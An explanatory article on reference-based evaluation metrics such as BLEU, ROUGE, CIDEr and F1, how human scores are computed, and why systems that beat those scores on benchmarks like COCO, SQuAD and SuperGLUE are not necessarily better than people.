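# What It Means When Models Beat Humans on Metrics Defined by Human References

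## How systems and people are scored against human references

Many tasks have many acceptable outputs, such as captioning a photograph, translating a sentence, summarising a news story or answering a question about a passage. To score an AI system on one of these tasks, researchers usually collect *references*, which are outputs that people produced for the same inputs. They then apply a *reference-based metric*, a formula that scores how similar an output is to the references. The same formula can score a person's output. Since the mid-2010s, systems have often scored higher than people on these metrics. Whether a higher score means that the system does the task better depends on what the formula measures and how researchers obtained the person's score.

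Researchers use formulas mainly because human judging takes so much labour. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that judging one large summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours of human labour, even with simple questions. A formula takes almost no effort to rerun, and the early ones are still widely used. Casola, Liu and colleagues, in *References Matter* (2025), found Lin's metric in 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2025), counted 71 automatic metrics across 314 captioning papers, but the vast majority of the papers relied on the same five: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. All but SPICE compare words and short phrases.

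### Exact match and F1

The simplest formulas come from question answering, where an answer is often a few words copied out of a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, used two. *Exact match* is the percentage of predictions that are identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are gone. *F1* gives partial credit. It treats the prediction and the reference as bags of words, ignoring order, and combines two fractions. Precision $P$ is the share of the prediction's words that also occur in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the prediction:

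$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the question is when the Battle of Hastings took place, the reference is "October 1066" and a system answers "in October 1066". Two of the answer's three words are in the reference, so $P=2/3$. Both of the reference's words are in the answer, so $R=1$. F1 is then $2\cdot\frac{2}{3}\,/\,\frac{5}{3}=0.8$, and exact match is 0. The answer is correct, but the extra word "in" keeps both scores below 1. An extra "the" would not have lowered either score.

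### BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

Longer texts need a formula that takes some account of word order. The usual device is the *n-gram*, a run of $n$ consecutive words.

BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002) for machine translation, starts from precision: what share of the candidate's n-grams occur in the references? Plain precision is easy to fool. The candidate "the the the the the the the" has perfect word precision against "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore *clips* each count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice there, and the clipped precision falls to 2/7. Over a whole test set, with $g$ running over the distinct n-grams of each candidate sentence $C$ and $R_j$ standing for that sentence's references,

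$$p_n=\frac{\sum_C\sum_{g}\min\left(\text{count}_C(g),\ \max_j \text{count}_{R_j}(g)\right)}{\sum_C\sum_{g}\text{count}_C(g)}$$

Precision alone would still favour very short outputs, since the two-word candidate "of the" can be fully precise and useless. So BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for $n=1$ to $4$ and multiplies it by a *brevity penalty*:

$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\left(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

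Here $c$ is the total length of the candidates and $r$ is the total length of the references, using for each sentence the reference closest in length to the candidate. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. The formula suits whole test sets much better than single sentences, because a single zero precision makes the geometric mean zero. For example, against the reference "October 1066", the candidate "In October 1066" has a one-word precision of 2/3 and a two-word precision of 1/2, but it scores zero because its only three-word phrase is not in the reference.

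ROUGE, Lin's family of metrics for summaries, leans towards recall. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate also contains:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\sum_{g\in \text{reference}}\text{count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{g\in \text{reference}}\text{count}(g)}$$

ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has length $L$, the reference $m$ words and the candidate $n$ words, then $R=L/m$, $P=L/n$, and

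$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

Lin compares two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". Each candidate shares one two-word phrase with the reference, so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L with $\beta=1$ gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. That is the right order, but the second candidate still gets half the maximum score despite reversing who killed whom, which shows how loosely word overlap tracks meaning. ROUGE-L scores also depend on $\beta$. The contest Lin describes made it so large that only recall counted, while Casola and colleagues report the balanced version under the same name.

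CIDEr is a captioning metric from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*. It gives more weight to informative phrases. Each n-gram in a sentence gets a *TF-IDF* weight, which is its frequency in the sentence multiplied by its rarity across the dataset:

$$g_k(s)=\frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\cdot\log\frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images with n-gram }k\text{ in a reference}}$$

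where $h_k(s)$ is the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in sentence $s$. "On a" turns up everywhere and counts for little, whereas "bald eagle" counts for a lot. The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector $\mathbf g^n$, and CIDEr averages the cosine similarity between the candidate $c$ and each of the $m$ references $s_j$, then averages again over $n=1$ to $4$:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf g^n(c)\cdot\mathbf g^n(s_j)}{\lVert\mathbf g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

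Most published figures use a variant, CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues designed to be harder to game. It limits the credit for repeated phrases, penalises captions that differ in length from the references, and multiplies the result by 10.

### Why the number of references matters

With several references, a metric also needs a rule for combining them. If the earlier answer "in October 1066" gets a second reference, "in the autumn of 1066", its F1 is 0.8 against the original reference and 0.57 against the new one. Exact match and F1 take the *best match*, which gives 0.8 here. CIDEr takes the *average*, which would give 0.69 if applied to F1. BLEU *pools* the n-grams, so a candidate can match words from different references. "October" is in one reference and "in" is in the other, so the one-word precision rises to 3/3. ROUGE has been computed with more than one rule. Lin first gives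 a formula that pools the references and then adopts the best match for the software, while Casola and colleagues compute both a best-match and an average version.

Under the best-match rule, adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it. The same is true of BLEU's pooled precisions. With averaging, adding a reference does not tend to raise the score, because the new reference is as likely to be a poor match as a good one.

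People's scores show how large the effect is. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes a set of photographs with five reference captions each, and forty for a random subset of 5,000 test images. The paper also scores one additional human caption per test image as if a system had produced it.

| Metric | Rule for combining references | Human score, 5 references | Human score, 40 references |
|---|---|---|---|
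| BLEU, single words only | pooled | 0.663 | 0.880 |
| BLEU, up to four words | pooled | 0.217 | 0.471 |
| ROUGE-L | best match | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr-D | average | 0.854 | 0.910 |

The people's BLEU score more than doubled between the two columns because there were eight times as many sentences to match, not because they got better at captioning. Their CIDEr-D score barely changed, and some of that change may come from using a different set of images, which also changes the rarity weights.

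A simple model in *Microsoft COCO Captions* helps explain the rise. In this model, each person who sees a certain thing in a picture has probability $q$ of mentioning it by a given word, independently of everyone else. A word that one person used then appears in at least one of $k$ other captions with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. For $q=0.3$, that is 30% with one reference, 83% with five and practically 100% with forty. A word like "bright", which people use inconsistently, therefore needs many more references to be likely to match than "elephant", which has a high $q$.

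Translation scores also rise with the number of references. Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator at 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, a gain of about a third for the same translations. They warned against even rough comparisons between evaluations with different numbers of references.

More references can also make a metric more trustworthy, depending on the metric. Vedantam and colleagues checked how often metrics matched people's judgments of which of two captions was more similar to a set of human captions. For ROUGE on single words, agreement rose from 0.63 with one reference to 0.77 with five, and kept rising up to about fifty. For BLEU on single words, agreement fell as references were added, which they attributed to the growing chance of matching a poor reference.

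With few references, the choice of references can decide which system wins. Casola and colleagues drew references at random, ranked a set of summarisation systems against them, and repeated this 100 times. With a single reference per document, any two rankings by BLEU or ROUGE agreed only very weakly to moderately on two of their three datasets, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Rankings were much more stable on the third dataset, where the summaries were at most 75 characters long. Papineni and colleagues found in 2002 that using a single reference did not change their ranking, but they were ranking three weak machine systems and two human translators. Those scores were mostly far apart, which made the test easy, whereas today's systems often score much closer together.

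### How a person gets a score

One usual way to obtain a *human score* is to collect an extra output from another person and score it against the full set of references, as the COCO captioning project did. *ReCoRD* (2018), a reading comprehension dataset, did the same with an additional worker's answer to each question.

The other way needs no new data. In *leave-one-out scoring*, one reference leaves the set and plays the part of the output, the remaining references score it, and the procedure repeats until every reference has had its turn. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, write it as follows for a metric $M$ and $C$ references:

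$$L_M=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}M\left(R_i,\ \{R_j: j\ne i\}\right)$$

*FQuAD* (2020), a French question-answering dataset, has three answers to each question, so each answer is scored against the other two and the human score is the mean of the three runs. SQuAD's human score comes from only one such run, which used the second answer to each question as the prediction. The choice of method can change the score considerably. *NewsQA* (2016), a rival dataset, cites SQuAD's human F1 as 0.905, but its own authors measured it as 0.807 using a different method.

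Whatever the method, people score well below the top of the scale, which is odd if the references are a gold standard. When Caglayan and colleagues scored human texts against each other, they got BLEU scores of 38.2 out of 100 for translations from Chinese and 19.5 for COCO captions. Casola and colleagues found that human summaries averaged between about 25 and 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L on their three datasets.

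People score below the maximum because a perfect score requires identical wording, and people word things differently. Berger and colleagues show a photograph with several valid captions that share no content words, so any of them would score badly against the others. Short answers copied from a passage leave much less room for variety, and human scores there are far higher. *FQuAD* reports human scores of 92.1% F1 but only 78.4% exact match on the test set of its first version. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches in their own data came from inessential words, as when one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair has an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of 0, with no real disagreement about the answer.

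The maximum score is even harder to reach on an averaging metric. CIDEr-D can reach 10, but only for a caption that matches every reference perfectly, which requires the references to match one another. The human score of 0.854 in the table is less than a tenth of that maximum. So a human score measures how much people's outputs resemble each other under a given formula. It is similar to *inter-annotator agreement*, the rate at which two people give the same item the same label, and it doesn't limit how high a system can score.

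Leave-one-out scoring can also put people at a disadvantage. With five references, each person is scored against only the other four. A system scored against all five has one more chance to match, which can raise its score under a best-match or pooled rule. On the COCO captions, an extra human caption has a BLEU of 0.217 against five references, while leave-one-out scoring against four gives 0.195. The two figures come from different sets of images, so they only hint at the size of the effect.

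The remedy is to leave out one reference when scoring the system too. Caglayan and colleagues score the system against each set of $C-1$ references and average the results. Lin built an equivalent procedure, called *jackknifing*, into the ROUGE software so that people and systems could be compared when the references are the only human summaries available. Collecting an extra human output avoids the problem, since the person and the system can then both be scored against the full set.

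### Closer, preferred or correct

Even a fair comparison of this kind shows only whether the system's output is *closer to the references* than a person's. Readers of a headline saying that a model beats humans may also infer that people would *prefer* the model's output and that it is *more correct* by an external criterion (a standard that does not depend on the references, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a checked proof).

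F1 measures word overlap with the reference, so a better answer can get a lower score. Suppose the reference for the date of the Battle of Hastings is "October 1066". A reader would probably prefer the full date, "14 October 1066", but it gets an F1 of 0.8, the same as "in October 1066" and less than the vaguer "October 1066", which gets 1. If the annotator had mistakenly written "October 1067", the correct answer "October 1066" would get 0.5, and a system that repeated the mistake would get full marks. Someone would have to consult the historical record to find the error, because nothing in the benchmark would reveal it.

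Real references contain mistakes and doubtful cases. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 SQuAD questions by hand, and for 6.1% of them they either disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer or found no unique answer.

In practice, too, people often prefer a caption other than the one most similar to a typical human description. The CIDEr paper reports this finding, noting that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like," and chooses to measure similarity. To test CIDEr against human judgement, the researchers therefore asked judges which of two sentences was more similar to a third. CIDEr picked the same winner as the judges 84% of the time, which is good evidence that it measures closeness but little evidence of which caption people would prefer.

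Human ratings can also depend on who the judges are. Papineni and colleagues used BLEU to score two human translators. A native English speaker scored 0.2571, and a translator who was native in neither Chinese nor English scored 0.1934. Ten native English speakers, judging only readability and fluency, also rated the first translator's work significantly higher. Ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could compare each translation with its source, could not distinguish the two in quality. Papineni and colleagues suggest that the bilingual judges focused more on accuracy than on fluency. If so, the gap of more than six points on BLEU's 100-point scale reflected fluency and perhaps not accuracy at all.

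Most captioning papers include no human evaluation. Of the 314 that Berger and colleagues reviewed, 94 included any, and only 6 of those reported how well the judges agreed with each other.

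## Where systems passed the human score

Because they had so little human judging to go by, researchers and companies often measured progress against the published human score. Between 2014 and 2021, systems reached or passed that score on a series of benchmarks. The table lists early cases by date, with CIDEr-D scores multiplied by 100, as in most captioning papers, so the human score of 0.854 on COCO appears as 85.4. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tests, metrics and ways of scoring people differ.

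| Date | Benchmark | Metric | People | System | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | COCO captions | BLEU | 21.7 | 29.1 | Microsoft |
| Spring 2015 | COCO captions | CIDEr-D | 85.4 | 94.3 | Google |
| October 2016 | Switchboard (telephone speech) | word error rate, lower is better | 5.9% | 5.9% | Microsoft |
| January 2018 | SQuAD 1.1 | exact match | 82.30 | 82.44 | Alibaba |
| July 2018 | CoNLL-2014 (grammar correction) | F0.5 | 72.6 | 75.7 | Microsoft |
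| September 2018 | SQuAD 1.1 | F1 | 91.22 | 91.68 | Microsoft |
| March 2019 | SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | 89.45 | 89.47 | HIT and iFLYTEK |
| By July 2019 | GLUE | average of nine tasks | 87.1 | 88.4 | Google and Carnegie Mellon |
| January 2021 | nocaps captions | CIDEr | 85.3 | 92.5 | Microsoft |
| January 2021 | SuperGLUE | average of eight tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 | Microsoft |
| August 2021 | VQA | accuracy | 80.8 | 81.3 | Alibaba |

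In seven of the eleven rows, the system beat the human score by less than 1.5 points or tied it. The three widest margins are all in captioning, where people have the most freedom in wording their output.

### Captioning

The first case is a captioning program described in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). The program finds words likely to describe a photograph, composes many candidate sentences from them and picks one. To the researchers' surprise, it scored 29.1 on BLEU, against 21.7 for people. They had set the weights for the final choice by maximising BLEU on other COCO images, an advantage that no human caption writer had. Judges rated the program's captions equal to or better than people's only 34% of the time.

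The result also depended on the metric. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) lists the scores of seven systems from that period on the official test images, each with five references. All seven beat people on BLEU, only two did on CIDEr-D, and none did on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word.

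Devlin and colleagues then entered a program that can only reuse captions people have already written. To caption a new photograph, it finds the training photographs that look most similar, usually between 50 and 200, and gathers the five human captions of each. It returns the caption that is most similar, on average, to a large cluster of the others. The program scored 27.9 on BLEU and 88.6 on CIDEr-D, passing people on both metrics but not on METEOR. On those two metrics, its captions matched the references better than people's did, even though each had been written about a different photograph.

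In the spring of 2015, COCO's organisers held a public contest. They ranked the teams by CIDEr-D and used human judges to choose the winners. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google's system came first on CIDEr-D and human captions came eighth. When the same captions were scored against forty references instead of five, the human ones came 3rd on METEOR, 6th on CIDEr-D, 11th on ROUGE and 13th on BLEU, out of 16. The human judges ranked the human captions first by a wide margin.

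Google's team had tuned its system to the contest metric too. One setting controlled how many partly written sentences the program kept while it searched for the most probable caption. A wider search should give better captions if the ones the model rates as most probable are also the ones people prefer. Vinyals and colleagues tried several widths, chose the one with the best CIDEr score, and were surprised that it was only three. No other single change raised their CIDEr score as much. The narrower search also reduced the share of captions that duplicated a training caption word for word, from 80% to 60%.

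The COCO leaderboard stayed open after the contest, and by 2021 the human entry had fallen to 250th place, according to *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021). The scores are more informative than the rank, which partly reflects how many teams submitted entries. For a random sample of 500 images, Kasai and colleagues scored one human caption and the output of four systems against the same four references, which removes the disadvantage that leave-one-out scoring can create. The human captions got a CIDEr score of 111.5, while those from the best system, Microsoft's VinVL, got 141.8. The human captions also scored lower than VinVL's on BLEU and ROUGE, and on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in two captions. They scored slightly higher, 0.791 to 0.784, on CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the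 image itself and uses no references.

By 2019, systems had long been outscoring people on COCO. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues built a harder benchmark, *nocaps*, whose 15,100 photographs include nearly 400 kinds of object that COCO's captions rarely or never mention, such as accordions and dolphins. They collected eleven captions for each photograph, held out one at random as the human entry and kept ten as references. The caption writers saw a list of the objects in the picture, because in a pilot study someone had described a red panda as "a brown rodent". The list made the human captions more accurate, but it may also have made them more alike, which would raise the human score. At its release, nocaps was the only captioning benchmark the researchers knew of where people still beat the best systems on automatic metrics.

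*VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Microsoft model surpassed the human CIDEr score on nocaps after training on 1.7 million photographs labelled with the names of objects and then on COCO's captions. In its announcement, Microsoft called the system's captions "more descriptive and accurate" than the ones people had written for the same images. A product notice, *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning* (2020), claimed human parity, which usually means that a system's output is indistinguishable in quality from a person's under some stated test. The Next Web's *Microsoft's image-captioning AI is pretty darn good at describing pictures* (2020) reported a little more cautiously that the system was more accurate than people "in limited tests".

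CIDEr measures similarity to the references, so a CIDEr score does not justify calling captions "accurate". Hu and colleagues also checked how well the captions named the objects in the pictures, which is closer to accuracy, but on that measure they compared their model with another system, not with people.

Later systems pulled much further ahead. OpenCodePapers, a site that collects benchmark results, lists people at 85.3 on nocaps, VinVL at 92.5 in January 2021, Microsoft's GIT at 123.4 in May 2022 and a model named Lyrics at 126.8 in December 2023. VinVL still trailed people on METEOR (27.6 to 28.2) and SPICE (13.1 to 14.7), whereas GIT led on every metric listed. Despite its overall lead, VinVL also trailed people by 78.0 to 91.6 on photographs that showed only novel objects, which nocaps was built to test. It led by 98.0 to 80.6 on photographs that showed only familiar objects.

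### Translation and summarisation

The record in translation is less clear. In 2002, Papineni and colleagues scored three commercial systems between 0.0527 and 0.0930 on BLEU, less than half the score of the weaker of two human translators. They wanted the metric to distinguish between human translators too, so that it would remain valid as machines approached human quality.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* (2006) that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One of their examples was a 2005 test of Arabic-to-English translation run by NIST, the US standards institute. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. It was also the only entry with human help. English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. Developers had tuned most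 of the higher-scoring entries to raise BLEU.

That may be one reason nobody treats a BLEU score above a human translator's as a milestone. The best-known claims of parity in translation, from 2018 and 2019, rely on human ratings. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) note in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the most widely accepted translation rankings also rely on them.

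Summarisation has few clear cases of systems passing the human score. Many of its datasets have only one reference per document, so leave-one-out scoring is impossible and there is no human score to pass. The Document Understanding Conferences, a series of contests run by NIST, did collect several human summaries per topic. In the 2005 to 2007 contests, systems came much closer to people on ROUGE than in the judges' ratings.

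### Question answering

The SQuAD case drew the most press attention. On 11 January 2018, an Alibaba model scored 82.44 on exact match, against 82.304 for people. A Microsoft model scored 82.65 at about the same time. Feldman (2018), in *AI Software Outperforms Humans on Reading Comprehension Test*, called this a slim margin. Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points amounts to about 13 questions in a test set of roughly 9,500. With that many questions, a score near 82 has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a different sample of questions could easily have reversed the order.

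People were also easiest to beat on exact match, because inessential words lowered their scores so much on that metric. They stayed ahead on F1 for another eight months. On Stanford University's leaderboard, a Microsoft entry scored 91.202 on 9 September 2018, just short of the human 91.221, and an improved version reached 91.677 on 26 September. Google's language model BERT scored 93.160 in October.

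The public claims were about reading in general. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). According to the story, the model answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the entire dataset, including the questions used for training. Microsoft's headline made the more modest claim that its AI could answer questions about a document "as well as a person".

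Two weeks later, Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) answered no. The British fact-checking charity pointed out that the answer to every SQuAD question is a piece of text in the paragraph provided, so a system can answer by cutting and pasting. It quoted one of SQuAD's creators, who had told a reporter that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder", and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who said that the human score was there to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure how well people read. A low human score on a question could simply mean that the question was vague. For example, one person gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two others gave "Scottish Parliament building".

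SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark, was ready within months. It adds over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, which crowdworkers wrote to resemble answerable ones. A system has to recognise these questions and abstain. The first entries, in May 2018, scored no higher than 66.3 on F1, against 89.452 for people. On 20 March 2019, an entry from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed people on both metrics, by 0.3 points on exact match and 0.02 on F1. The best entry, from June 2021, scores about 4 points higher than people on each.

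Systems also passed people on CoQA, where the task is to answer a series of conversational questions about a passage. By 2023 the human score ranked seventh, 2 points behind the leader, according to Declerck and colleagues.

VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, makes explicit use of disagreement among people. Ten people answer each question, and an answer $a$ that $n(a)$ of them gave earns

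$$\text{acc}(a)=\min\left(\frac{n(a)}{3},\,1\right)$$

An answer that three or more people gave therefore gets full marks. To treat people and systems alike, the official procedure compares each answer with those of nine people at a time and averages over the ten ways of leaving one person out. Suppose eight people say a coat is "blue" and two say "navy". A system that answers "blue" gets 1. A system that answers "navy" matches two people in eight of the ten groups and one person in the other two, so it gets $(8\cdot\frac23+2\cdot\frac13)/10=0.6$. One of the two people who said "navy", scored against the other nine, gets only 1/3.

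In August 2021 Alibaba announced that its system had scored 81.26% on VQA, compared with 80.83% for people, and presented this as a machine surpassing people at understanding images. It had made a similar claim about reading in 2018, based on a similar margin.

### Language understanding

Researchers soon began to combine several tasks into one score. GLUE, which appeared in 2018, averages nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The output is usually a label or a rating, so the human score measures how often people agree with the labels in the dataset. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reports that BERT scored 80.2 and that by early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, against 87.1 for people. That system beat people on only four of the nine tasks. On a separate set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular kinds of inference, models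 scored 0.42 and people 0.80.

Wang and colleagues, several of whom had created GLUE, concluded that it could no longer measure progress properly and replaced it with SuperGLUE. They chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing systems could not. They also required each task to have an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgement, and noted that some text generation tasks fail this requirement because of problems with BLEU and ROUGE.

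Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human average on the new benchmark in January 2021, about a year and a half after its release, scoring 90.3 to 89.8. One of the benchmark's tasks asks whether a passage implies a given statement. In 2019 the best system was nearly eight points behind people on this task, and Wang and colleagues expected the rest of the gap to be difficult to close. But by 2023 a system had scored 96.0, against 93.6 for people.

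Declerck and colleagues compared the five leading systems with people on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and two diagnostic sets. On six of the ten, at least one system scored higher than people. The largest lead was 7.8 points, on questions that require several sentences of a passage to answer. People stayed ahead on the other four, including a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (80.0 to 77.7) and a test of what a pronoun refers to (100 to 98.6). The system with the highest average scored −0.4 on one of the diagnostic sets, where guessing would score 0 and people scored 76.6. The diagnostic sets do not count towards the average, so its developers may not have tried to do well on them, but the ranking would be the same if they had tried and failed.

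### Grammar correction and speech

In grammatical error correction, a system edits a learner's essay and earns credit for edits that a human corrector also made. The usual metric, F0.5, is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, on the view that a wrong correction does more harm than a missed one. Correctors often disagree about what to change. Researchers had ten people correct the essays in the CoNLL-2014 test set and scored each person against the other nine. The average was about 72.6 out of 100. In July 2018, a team at Microsoft reported a system score of 75.7 and described this as human-level performance.

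Conversational speech recognition is different because it has very nearly one right answer, the words the speakers said. The metric is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. In October 2016 Microsoft announced human parity on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls, with an error rate of 5.9% for both its system and professional transcribers. A few months later IBM had people transcribe the same recordings with more care and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, while its own system scored 5.5%. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% in August 2017, ten months after the company had announced human parity.

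In 2020 Xuedong Huang, a technical fellow at Microsoft, counted "five major human parities" in five years: speech recognition, translation, conversational question answering, reading comprehension and captioning. The evidence for them varies a great deal and includes transcription errors, human ratings of translations, exact matches with crowdworkers' answers and the similarity of captions to other captions.

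### Beyond the test set

A leaderboard gives reliable evidence only of the order of its entries on a particular metric and test set, and even a small change of material can change that order. By 2020 the best SQuAD models were more than 4 points ahead of people on F1. When researchers then wrote similar questions about other material, the models' F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores hardly fell, and people matched or beat the models' original scores.

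The order also reveals little about general ability, because most of the systems that passed people had trained on thousands of examples from the same benchmark. Declerck and colleagues report that in early 2023 ChatGPT, which had not had that kind of training, scored well below both people and the specialised systems on several SuperGLUE tasks. On one task, which involves choosing which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, ChatGPT got 58.0, the best specialised system got 99.4 and people got 100. Guessing would get 50. The specialised systems would have looked far more capable than ChatGPT on the leaderboard, although they could do much less outside their own tasks.

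Most of these leaderboards now get few new entries. The top entries for both versions of SQuAD date from the summer of 2021, and as of May 2024 the newest entry on either leaderboard was from September 2023. Developers of leading language models have largely switched from SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE to harder tests. Captioning benchmarks have changed less. Codesota's *Image captioning*, a register of current benchmarks, still lists COCO and nocaps in 2026 and calls CIDEr the dominant metric.

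## Why a system can match people better than people match one another

In several of these cases, a system matched people's answers better than other people did. A system can do this by giving the *consensus answer*, the answer closest on average to everyone's. People's answers scatter around a centre, and that centre is closer to a typical person's answer than another person's answer is. Many researchers had wrongly assumed that if two people label the same items and agree 80% of the time, no system can agree with them more often than that.

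### Ratings, labels and captions

Suppose half of a large group of teachers give an essay 6 out of 10 and the other half give it 8. Two teachers chosen at random give the same mark half the time and differ by 2 marks the other half, so the squared difference between them averages 2. A system that gives the essay 7 differs from every teacher by 1 mark, so its squared difference from them averages 1, even though no teacher gave that mark.

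The same ratio holds for any set of ratings. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the ratings of two people chosen independently from a group whose ratings have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Then

$$E[(X-Y)^2]=E[(X-\mu)^2]+E[(Y-\mu)^2]=2s^2,\qquad E[(X-\mu)^2]=s^2$$

Two people each contribute their own deviation from the mean, whereas the mean contributes none, so the expected squared error is half as large.

For labels, the consensus answer is the majority label. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment rude and 30% would not. Two people agree if both say yes, which happens 49% of the time, or if both say no, which happens 9% of the time. That makes 58%. A system that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. With more than two labels, if a share $p_k$ of people choose label $k$, two people agree with probability

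$$\sum_k p_k^2\ \le\ \max_k p_k\sum_k p_k=\max_k p_k$$

and the right-hand side is how often the most popular label matches a person. The two sides are equal only if everyone agrees or the labels that people use are equally popular.

For CIDEr, captions are vectors of phrase weights, compared by cosine similarity. Scale each person's vector to length 1 and call it $\mathbf v$, and let $\mathbf m$ be the average of these vectors over everyone who might have written a caption. If everyone wrote the same caption, $\mathbf m$ would also have length 1, and the more people's captions vary, the shorter it gets. For two independent people with vectors $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf w$, and for the direction $\mathbf u=\mathbf m/\lVert\mathbf m\rVert$ in which the average points,

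$$E[\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf w]=\mathbf m\cdot\mathbf m=\lVert\mathbf m\rVert^2,\qquad E[\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf u]=\frac{\mathbf m\cdot\mathbf m}{\lVert\mathbf m\rVert}=\lVert\mathbf m\rVert$$

The square of a number between 0 and 1 is smaller than the number itself. So if people score 0.36 against one another, the consensus direction scores 0.60 against them.

| People's answers | One person against another | Consensus answer against a person | Example |
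|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with variance $s^2$ | squared error $2s^2$ | squared error $s^2$ | 2 and 1 |
| Labels with shares $p_k$ | agreement $\sum_k p_k^2$ | agreement $\max_k p_k$ | 58% and 70% |
| Unit vectors with mean $\mathbf m$ | cosine $\lVert\mathbf m\rVert^2$ | cosine $\lVert\mathbf m\rVert$ | 0.36 and 0.60 |

A system can always give the majority label, but there may be no caption whose vector points in the same direction as the average of many human captions. That average might contain 0.6 of "dog", 0.3 of "puppy" and 0.2 of "on the grass", while a real caption has to use whole words in a grammatical order.

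But to outscore people, a system only has to be closer to the consensus than people typically are. A caption at an angle $\theta$ to the consensus direction scores $\lVert\mathbf m\rVert\cos\theta$ on average, which beats the human score whenever $\cos\theta$ is greater than $\lVert\mathbf m\rVert$. In the caption example, the system's similarity to the consensus direction has to exceed 0.60, the average for people's captions. In the rudeness example, a system that gives the majority label a fraction $q$ of the time agrees with a random person with probability $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$. This exceeds the human agreement rate of 58% once $q$ exceeds 0.7, which is how often people give the majority label.

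This explains how Devlin and colleagues' 2015 program could outscore people on COCO by reusing captions that people had written for other photographs. It chose captions close to what people typically write.

### The consensus score

The human score shows how well one person's answer matches another's, but not how much better a system could do. The *consensus score* shows this by measuring how well a consensus answer would match individual people's references. In the rudeness example, the human score is 58% and the consensus score is 70%. A system that scores 65% beats the human score, although it still gives the minority label one time in eight. A system without access to the references can score above 70% only by luck.

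A system that scores between the human score and the consensus score may be better than an individual at predicting what people usually say. For captions, that range is wide. The human CIDEr score of 111.5 in Kasai and colleagues' COCO sample corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root of 0.11 is about 0.33, so the consensus score could be as high as about 330. VinVL's 141.8 was less than half of that. The 330 figure is rough because CIDEr-D has penalties that do not fit the formula, and real sentences may not come close to the consensus direction.

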